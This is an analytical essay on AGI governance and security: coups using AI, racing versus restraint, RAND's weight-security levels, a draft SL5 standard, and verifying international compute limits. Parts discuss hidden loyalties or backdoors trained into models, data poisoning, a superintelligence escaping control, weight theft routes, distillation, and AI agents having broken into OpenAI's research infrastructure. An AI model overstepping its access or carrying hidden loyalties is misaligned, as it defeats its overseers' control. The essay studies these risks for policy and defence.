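A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, and soldiers can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey no one else. An insider at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. A small group could keep exclusive access to an AI with superhuman skill in hacking, weapons design and planning.

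A single secret project makes the last of these easier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralising the work would be bad because it concentrates power, though it calls the overall balance very unclear. Forethought considers even the gain in security uncertain. A single project has more resources and fewer systems to guard, but it doesn't necessarily have fewer components that can fail, and it may provoke larger attacks sooner. Governments could also help several companies with security.

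An international project could also escape the control of the states that set it up. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world. That project could choose whether to publish its models or hand the weights to political leaders. Forethought admits that this scenario is speculative. If it is right, the voting rules that states wrote for a joint project would matter only as long as the people running it chose to obey them.

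The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties advocacy group, criticises NSPM-11, the June memorandum under which agencies offer AI companies help with security, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objects that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny for others and set minimum practices for managing risk. The new memorandum requires AI to be consistent with the law but gives agencies no comparable framework. It also refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although, as EPIC points out, the constitution protects noncitizens in the country too.

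These arguments don't oppose guarding weights. The White House could have kept all the old safeguards and still helped companies keep out spies. Davidson and colleagues recommend strong information security because an intruder or a rogue employee could otherwise plant a hidden loyalty or take a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. They also want developers to tell outsiders what their models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power, none of which requires releasing the weights.

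Security and openness do conflict in one case, the search for hidden loyalties in a model. An auditor needs deep access to the model, and under a system of clearances the government decides who gets that access and what they may say afterwards. Cleared overseers are better than none, but they aren't always enough. Congress's intelligence committees and a special court knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, but the public found out only in 2013, through Edward Snowden's leak. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme.

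Most of the danger comes from secrecy without independent oversight, and the strictest forms of security make such oversight harder. This argument counts against Aschenbrenner's government project, Arnold's plan to classify the methods for building high-risk models, and a joint international project. It is weaker against a licensing scheme that leaves several developers in business. A halt agreement would give two governments a great deal of power over research, but there would be no AGI for anyone to seize.

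### Openness against containment

Openness can mean publishing a model's weights or publishing information about the model and what has gone wrong with it. People often defend both with the same examples, but only publishing the weights conflicts with the security condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for open weights on the grounds that competition prevents dangerous dependence on a few companies and that defenders need powerful tools too. Google, for example, has added language models to the fuzzers it uses to test open-source software. If only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that much safety research requires. Developers in poorer countries could add that no foreign government can switch off an open model.

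The main objection is that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A browser's maker can fix a flaw that outsiders find by sending everyone an update. If outsiders find that an open-weight model is good at designing pathogens, however, the developer can't remove that skill from copies people have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such releases cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would affect only later models.

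Much also depends on when attackers get a new model. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the frontier, and the maker of hospital software needs four months to find and fix the flaws a new model can detect. If the developer gives the software maker early access, the repairs are finished two months before attackers can download an equally good model. If the developer publishes the weights at once, or a spy steals and leaks them in the first week, attackers have about four months to exploit the flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing takes the early-access approach, giving selected organisations a model with strong hacking skills so that they can secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient. The approach depends on good security during those six months, even if the developer intends to publish everything afterwards.

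The case for open information is stronger. Anna August, an AI auditor, describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but began opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but made no official record, because no rule required one. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) sees the same gap in the summer's break-ins, where people inside OpenAI had noticed warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company knew. She wants developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products. A developer could do all this while keeping its weights secure and without slowing development.

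The argument for openness is mainly an objection to the security condition, because a rule that model weights must be secured at SL4 forbids publishing them. It applies to a halt agreement mostly where the agreement restricts what researchers may publish and teach. Licensing and inspection should become easier if developers have to report more.

### What delay would cost

According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. If they are right, each year of delay would lead to preventable deaths. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI led to treatments that prevented just 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths.

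A drug discovered a year later reaches patients a year later than it otherwise would, even if its clinical trial takes eight years. The common answer that trials are the bottleneck, rather than drug discovery, therefore works only if there are too few trial places, so that extra drugs would have to wait. Kapoor and colleagues would rather improve the trials, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. That could save lives with existing AI, even during a halt.

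The economic cost is easier to estimate, at least in theory. If generative AI adds 0.7% a year to world output, as the Goldman Sachs forecast implies, delaying all of that growth by one year would cost 0.7% of output in each of ten years, or about $8 trillion in total at today's output of roughly $115 trillion. But much of this gain should come from businesses learning to use existing models, and MIRI's halt agreement would let them continue doing so. The loss from delaying AGI alone could be far smaller, or far larger if AGI would transform the economy.

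Supporters of a halt can accept these figures and still disagree. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay that led to 600,000 deaths would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations because, they argue, nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They say the same about the benefits lost by restricting AI, and the 1% above is a guess. Almost everyone will think some delay is worth the lives lost, except people who put the chance of extinction at zero, who will think none is.

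Delay could also give the lead to a less careful state. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha thinks that such language, like talk of rogue machine minds, distorts policy. But the worry behind it is reasonable if the United States acts alone. A strict security rule that delayed American developers by a year would give Chinese developers a year to catch up, minus whatever progress they lost by no longer being able to steal from American developers. An agreement that bound both countries would not have this effect as long as both kept to it. So the argument counts against the security condition and against treaties that leave out a major power. The lost medical and economic gains count against any condition that takes time to meet.

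### Would faster development be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that building artificial general intelligence quickly may make war less likely, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She starts from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, and both end up less safe. Uncertainty drives this process, and Kreps thinks it led to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. AI makes the uncertainty worse, because satellite images can show how many missiles a rival has but not what its AI models can do.

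Kreps considers the dangerous time to be before AGI, when everyone knows something powerful is coming but not who is close to building it. Shortening that period would leave fewer chances for a fatal mistake. Once AGI exists, she expects it to reduce misunderstanding by forecasting how a crisis would unfold. A government considering a blockade could ask how the other side would interpret it and how it might respond. Rival states could build separate forecasting systems and test them under common rules, so that they at least start from similar expectations.

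Kreps assumes that governments will be transparent enough to follow one another's progress through published tests, the scale of training runs and similar signs. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out, and that China might prefer secrecy. Governments that share forecasts could also all be wrong in the same way. Most of the benefit seems to come from transparency, which states could have without hurrying. Haste may even reduce transparency, since a developer a few weeks ahead of its rivals has a good reason to hide how it got there.

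Her timeline is also longer than many forecasts. In 2025 she put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would make the dangerous period long enough to be worth shortening. Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, the ambiguous period is already short, and rushing saves little time while leaving less for testing. Brundage notes that companies used to hold models back for many months but by 2025 were giving outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

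Kreps's argument counts against weapons-grade secrecy, because rivals have to guess what hidden projects are doing. It also counts against a halt that keeps states in the ambiguous period for decades. But she proposes tracking computing power and auditing hardware so that states can see what others are doing, and an international licensing scheme would need much the same measures.

### "The Manhattan Trap"

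*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) challenges the claim that a state must race because its rivals will. It assumes, as the case for racing must, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know what is at stake. It then examines what else follows from these assumptions.

One consequence is a danger of war. If superintelligence would let the United States defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China should see an American project as a threat to its existence and consider attacking the data centres before the work is finished. The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. If China doesn't understand the danger, there is no race. The United States probably couldn't hide a project that uses huge data centres. And if China expects to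 win, it must be very close behind, which leaves the Americans no spare time for safety.

This creates a problem for the security condition. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears, but if security stops them, the rival is left with force. Moving everything to one fortified site also gives it a single target. Katzke and Futerman may overstate how readily a nuclear power would bomb another's territory, but better security does remove one peaceful way to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

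The assumptions also make the technology more dangerous to its owner. To beat every other military and every other AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its developers the least time to learn to control it. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, rejects the assumption that AGI would give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's weapons. He argues that nobody could test such an attack and that the defender could use decoys or other ways to deliver its bombs. If he is right and leaders believe him, the strongest reason for racing disappears, along with much of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

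Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs to a state choosing what to do:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice when p is above 1/9 (about 11%), so even poor verification would be enough.

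The low figure depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which assumes that a state gains little from racing even with no competitor. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but a leader who thinks it unlikely would set this payoff much higher. If racing alone is worth 9 and racing together 4, holding back is better only if p, the chance that the rival also holds back, exceeds 80%. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting the rival is not enough to make restraint the better choice. Katzke and Futerman say their argument still holds if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, but that it then needs much better verification. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead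 countries to a moratorium.

Verification would have to reduce the risk of a rival building superintelligence enough to make stopping the safer choice, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence will escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections could cut the 20% to 5%, it should stop, even if it still fears both outcomes as much as before.

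Katzke and Futerman therefore argue for an international condition and against racing to build AGI under tight security. To show that inspections could work, they borrow a theory from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the economy doesn't depend on it. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, conclude that AI fails on both counts. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but expect a superintelligence project to stand out. That is plausible for a secret military programme at a remote site, but much less so if superintelligence arrives as the next version of a commercial product, trained in the same data centres as the last one.

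## Can AI developers be protected against state spies and hackers?

Requiring weapons-grade security before anyone builds AGI makes sense only if developers could achieve it. On the public evidence, the leading developers can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. Nobody has yet built a site that could keep out such a state, and the people drafting a standard for this kind of site hope to make one possible by 2028 or 2029.

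### How RAND set its levels

RAND identified possible attacks first, then worked out defences against them. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve spying, such as bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery, or reading the signals a machine gives off as it runs. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers. Most of the methods have worked in real attacks. RAND included a few others because experts thought them likely or knew of secret cases.

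The experts then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each of the five classes of attacker, based on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 security. RAND roughly averaged the scores and treated any result above 1 as feasible. Defences against a method start at the security level that matches the weakest attacker able to use it. Eight of the 38 methods were beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook all eight.

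RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) rest on expert judgement, which is weakest for the highest levels. The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND suspects its estimates are too optimistic about defenders' chances, because most state operations never become public. It also assumed a foreign attacker, and a company would have a much harder time protecting its model weights from its own government.

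The scores describe single operations, but a state can try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 class a year. If 20 of those operations targeted one developer in a year, and each had an independent 5% chance of stealing its weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

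Each column adds to the one before it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Central, restricted systems on dedicated machines | Isolated systems, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A fully separate network, with strong protection against leaks through emissions or timing |
| Access | Interfaces that make copying hard; several people approve sensitive actions | Special hardware at every external connection; encryption during use, when available | Supervision for everyone; no spare way in if a key is lost |
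| Buildings | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, complete entry logs, no devices near the weights | Much heavier guarding and rigorous device inspections |
| People | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and key staff |
| Suppliers | Security as good as the developer's own | Audited hardware code; only approved software | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
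| Testing | Elite outside teams attack the system | Testers who know how intelligence agencies work try to take the weights | A constant search for undiscovered flaws |

The biggest change comes at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. Developers may have to redesign their data centres, and researchers lose much convenience. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on output speed, which some considered an excellent defence and others considered useless and harmful to legitimate work. Nearly all favoured confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even from the rest of the machine while processing it. RAND thought this would be feasible soon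 but was not ready in mid-2024.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Paying customers use models over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Its SL5 benchmark exempts models in production use from complete isolation, which leaves a large gap that RAND wants new hardware to fill. Developers also depend on vulnerable suppliers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI found Chinese components in data centres that could give attackers a back door. These components had no alternative because China dominates the supply chain, so a developer can't solve the problem just by spending more.

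### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It draws on a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgements list the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic, though not as endorsers. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

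The draft has 43 controls, adapted from a catalogue that American government agencies already use. Ten of them add little to existing federal guidance on supply chains. A real SL5 site would need many more, but Thiergart and colleagues chose to start with the controls that take years to prepare.

One proposal is a network with no connection to the internet, on which staff and AI models would do research. Inside it, "weight enclaves", each in a single building, would hold the model weights and run only tested and signed code. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave per second, so even an undetected thief would need too long to steal a whole model.

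A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If outgoing data were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying the weights out would take 116 days. That limit would allow about 25,000 tokens of text per second, enough for 250 AI agents each writing 100 tokens per second. A commercial service sending a million tokens per second would need a limit 40 times higher, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the weights in under three days. The method therefore suits a model that a developer uses internally for research much better than one with hundreds of millions of customers.

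Four parts of the plan need an early start:

- **Chips.** Designers have to build in security features before a chip goes into production. The draft wants AI chips to shut the host computer out of their memory, refuse unsigned code and resist tampering. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this, and that commercial guarantees do not cover physical attacks.
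- **Buildings.** The secure areas have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and interlocking doors that admit people one group at a time. Cabinets around the most sensitive machines must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power.
- **People.** Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas without an escort, and always in pairs. The company needs time to build a vetting programme and put staff through it.
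- **Suppliers.** Developers have to list and assess their suppliers, pass the rules down to subcontractors, and test samples of the chips they buy.

Even a developer that followed the whole draft might not reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. They don't know whether private vetting is good enough without government help, how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how far privacy law in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they propose. They are also unsure whether encrypted links between distant sites could resist attack by a state. If the links couldn't, developers might have to carry data between enclaves on physical drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

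The draft borrows heavily from the rules for classified facilities, but those rules do not guarantee security either. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press, also describes a letter in which more than 100 security experts called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, other models can find such flaws too. This helps defenders who search their systems first, but meeting an existing government standard does not show that a site is safe.

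### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

A speed limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 30-kilobyte memo describing a new training method would take about a third of a second to send, and a researcher could carry the idea out in their head.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to repeat RAND's exercise for insights and found 44 attack methods. Six were new, including recruiting former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. How hard an insight is to protect depends on how complicated it is, how many people need it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. An insight's value has little to do with these factors. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models was one of the most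 valuable ideas in the field, but it was simple enough to reveal in casual conversation.

The experts worried most about people. Several methods looked feasible even for amateurs, because they exploit ordinary mistakes such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless handling of departing staff. A developer can fix many of these cheaply, so the first two levels of insight security consist of good practice that many companies may already follow.

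From level 3 upward, the main defence is to divide the work into compartments so that no single spy can learn everything. Level 3 adds formal compartments, labels on documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At level 4, employees need approval to publish, must report certain relationships, and must follow strict rules on foreign travel. They must also take holidays, because whoever covers their job may discover something they have been hiding. At level 5, nobody may work remotely on protected insights or work in more than one of the top compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

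The separation between teams that level 5 requires is hard to reconcile with AI research, which often combines ideas about data with ideas about training or chips. AI tools make separation even harder, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one team's secrets to another. Level 4 bans assistants that run on outside computers.

Experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while those from intelligence agencies mostly thought these measures essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts have probably seen more of the relevant attacks, although they may be used to budgets and working habits that no company would accept.

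### How secure developers are now

The newest public evidence is a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the story and cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said neither was fully at SL3. Mehta's account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story.

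Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders can miss both defences and weaknesses, so this is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, but a weaker reason to doubt the main finding. According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 treats sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The report adds that no frontier developer is secure enough against them. RAND's definition of SL3 covers insiders as senior as a member of the research leadership, so this admission fits Rosen's view that Anthropic has not fully reached SL3.

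Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, and in 2025 Thiergart guessed that they were between SL2 and SL3. These estimates may not be independent, because the few people who know the companies' defences tend to talk to one another. But nobody in this debate has publicly argued that any developer is at SL4.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows that an expensive data centre gives little protection if outsiders can use a supplier's account.

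CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reports that this was part of a bug-hunting programme. Inviting outsiders to look for flaws is sensible, and RAND expects it of companies from SL2 upwards. Breaking into a company's systems also falls well short of stealing its model weights.

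More worryingly, Hacktron's team needed only three people, while RAND's SL3 attacker is a team of ten experienced professionals working for months. If AI can do the work of the other seven, a scale that ranks attackers by headcount and budget is already out of date, and a developer that met SL3 in 2024 may need stronger defences to keep out the same criminals today. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, so the change may not favour attackers permanently.

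Developers are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. At SL4, RAND asks for experience with intelligence agencies, and former intelligence officers are the obvious source. Within months, they can change how a company vets staff and responds to suspicious approaches, but shielded buildings and new chips will still take years.

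These measures mostly guard against outside attackers, but AI agents have broken into other systems, including parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, so developers must also guard against the agents they run.

### Would SL5 arrive in time?

The SL5 draft is meant above all for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. If those forecasts are right, protection planned for 2028 or 2029 would arrive at about the same time as the systems that need it, or later.

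METR's measurements suggest the same. In November 2026 it reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If the trend continued unchanged, the horizon t months later would be

27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

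| Date | Extrapolated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | About 350 hours, or nine working weeks |
| Start of 2029 | About 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years |
| End of 2029 | About 36,000 hours, or 18 working years |

This is a crude extrapolation. METR mostly tests models on software tasks, no such trend lasts forever, and finishing a long task half the time is different from running a research laboratory. But if the trend holds, a year's delay in the SL5 programme would mean protecting models with a time horizon ten times longer. According to METR, the July 2026 models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research, so there is little room for delay.

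Switching SL5 on also takes six months. A developer that waits until a model is clearly worth stealing will hold it behind weaker defences during that time, and a thief needs to succeed only once. To avoid this, the developer would have to start the switch before training the model.

### Copying abilities without stealing anything

Even if data-centre security were perfect, rivals would still have three legal or semi-legal ways to catch up. The most direct is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, which a rival can do through ordinary customer accounts without access to the weights. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $10,000, the whole budget of an SL2 attacker.

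Just Security traces allegations of distillation back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. Disclosures in February 2026 described distillation on an industrial scale, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. The American government issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, thinks distillation is partly why Chinese models have improved so fast. It is hard to tell how much it has helped, because the same companies have strong researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for instance, credit DeepSeek's success partly to its own technical innovations.

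Sellers can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer asks, looking for suspicious patterns, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. The rival still needs chips and a capable model to train, and it learns mainly what its questions bring out. It also cannot distil a model it has no access to, which is probably why the SL5 draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect.

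A second route is to download an open-weight model. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost about five times as much to run. A spy who stole GPT-5.5 that month would have gained little beyond what anyone could download for free. Benchmarks may overstate what such models can do, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports doubts that China has the computing power and infrastructure needed to compete at the frontier. But the security expert Alex Stamos warns that China may have excellent models it has not published.

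The third is independent discovery. Competing researchers read the same papers and face the same problems, so they often find the same solutions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. Researchers also lawfully take insights with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor.

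### What protecting weights still achieves

All three routes take time, and none gives a rival the newest unreleased model. In the June article, the former White House adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Theft could remove that lead overnight. On METR's trend, six to nine months of progress means a time horizon three to six times longer, so even this short lead is a large difference in ability. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, says that theft could erase "potentially years" of advantage. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's estimate, unless a stolen model also speeds up the thief's own research considerably.

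Protecting the weights also helps prevent misuse. A customer who tricks a model into helping with a crime gets a few bad answers, and the company can close the account, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model to refuse nothing and run it without monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* makes this distinction and recommends research on chips that only run models and permit very few operations. Engineers may be able to secure such a chip much more thoroughly than a general-purpose processor with billions of transistors.

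Protection probably helps most against attackers who could not catch up by themselves. China can train models close to the frontier, so a theft would save it months. A criminal syndicate or a terrorist group could never train one, so a theft would give it an ability it might otherwise wait years for. SL3 is meant to stop such groups, and SL4 would also stop most states' routine operations. Both are much easier to reach than SL5. A developer that cannot reach SL5 by 2028 can still prevent many of the worst thefts, though not the one that Aschenbrenner and Arnold fear most.

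Keeping attackers away from the weights also makes it harder for them to plant the backdoors that worry Nevo. Preventing backdoors remains just as important even if developers abroad release open weights or the lead shrinks.

### What security would cost in research speed

Nobody has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a frontier developer. RAND's experts most disputed the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Many researchers now write and test code interactively when investigating how a model works. Under the SL5 draft, they could not do this inside a weight enclave. They would have to write the code elsewhere, submit it for testing and signing, and wait. Experiments that don't need direct access to the protected weights could run in the rest of the network with less delay.

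A rough calculation can estimate how likely theft must be for strict security to be worth the delay. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and strict security slows its research by 20%, or 2.4 months a year. A theft would erase the whole eight-month lead. If existing security would fail to stop the theft and the new measures would certainly prevent it, they are worth the delay when the chance of theft exceeds 2.4 ÷ 8, or 30% a year. If better tools cut the slowdown to 5%, that threshold falls to 7.5%. This calculation includes only the lead over a rival. Anyone who also fears misuse by criminals should accept a larger slowdown, and anyone who thinks slower progress is good will see little downside to the delay.

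Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on both sides of this choice mostly accepted that strong security would be expensive and that weaker measures would not stop a state. The experts disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense. For a company, the answer also depends on its competitors, which is part of what a former member of Anthropic's security team calls the "incentive problem" in the talk *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser quoted in the Financial Times story, thinks the developers could do much more and should be required to.

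## Can compliance with an international agreement be verified?

Inspectors with free access could probably monitor the largest data centres closely enough to detect a frontier training run. They would struggle to find a few hundred hidden chips, and might never notice a small research group. Whether compliance can be verified therefore depends mostly on how small a violation inspectors are expected to detect.

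Inspectors have three things to check: that nobody is hiding a large cluster of AI chips, that declared clusters do only what their owners declare, and that banned research has stopped. Any agreement that limits training needs the first two checks. The third applies only to agreements that also restrict research, such as MIRI's draft.

### How many chips a violation takes

MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching the limit then takes

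10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A cheat can use many chips briefly or a few chips for a long time.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | About 10 MW of power, and cooling towers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 1 MW, and chillers like those on a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | Nine and a half months | About 0.1 MW, in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

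The last column draws on *How to Catch a GPU*, which estimates that satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW. One program for sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. None of the owners was trying to hide their data centre. If an owner did try, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

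Satellite monitoring alone is therefore not enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would work much better for the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre proposed, because reaching that limit takes 100,000 chips nine and a half months. A stricter limit gives more protection in theory, but compliance is much harder to verify.

Inspectors could count chips instead of looking for buildings. The same paper uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owner, but matched only 15% of the total to a particular site. More work would trace many of the others, but might still leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. To be sure nobody was hiding 100 chips, inspectors would need a count accurate to one chip in 200,000.

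New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for MIRI, therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than trying to find secret data centres. That works for chips made after an agreement begins, but for the millions already sold, inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and informants.

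### How better algorithms erode the limit

The table shows how much compute it would take to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run from the agreement's first year, assuming the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold each year. Ho and colleagues estimated roughly that pace for language models.

| Years later | FLOP needed | Chips needed to finish within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 79 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 26 |
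| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3 |

After about 18 months, a cheater could do it with 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered. Lowering the limit every year would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this search will fail before other parts of an agreement do. Monitoring known chips is less affected, because inspectors watch each one regardless of the limit.

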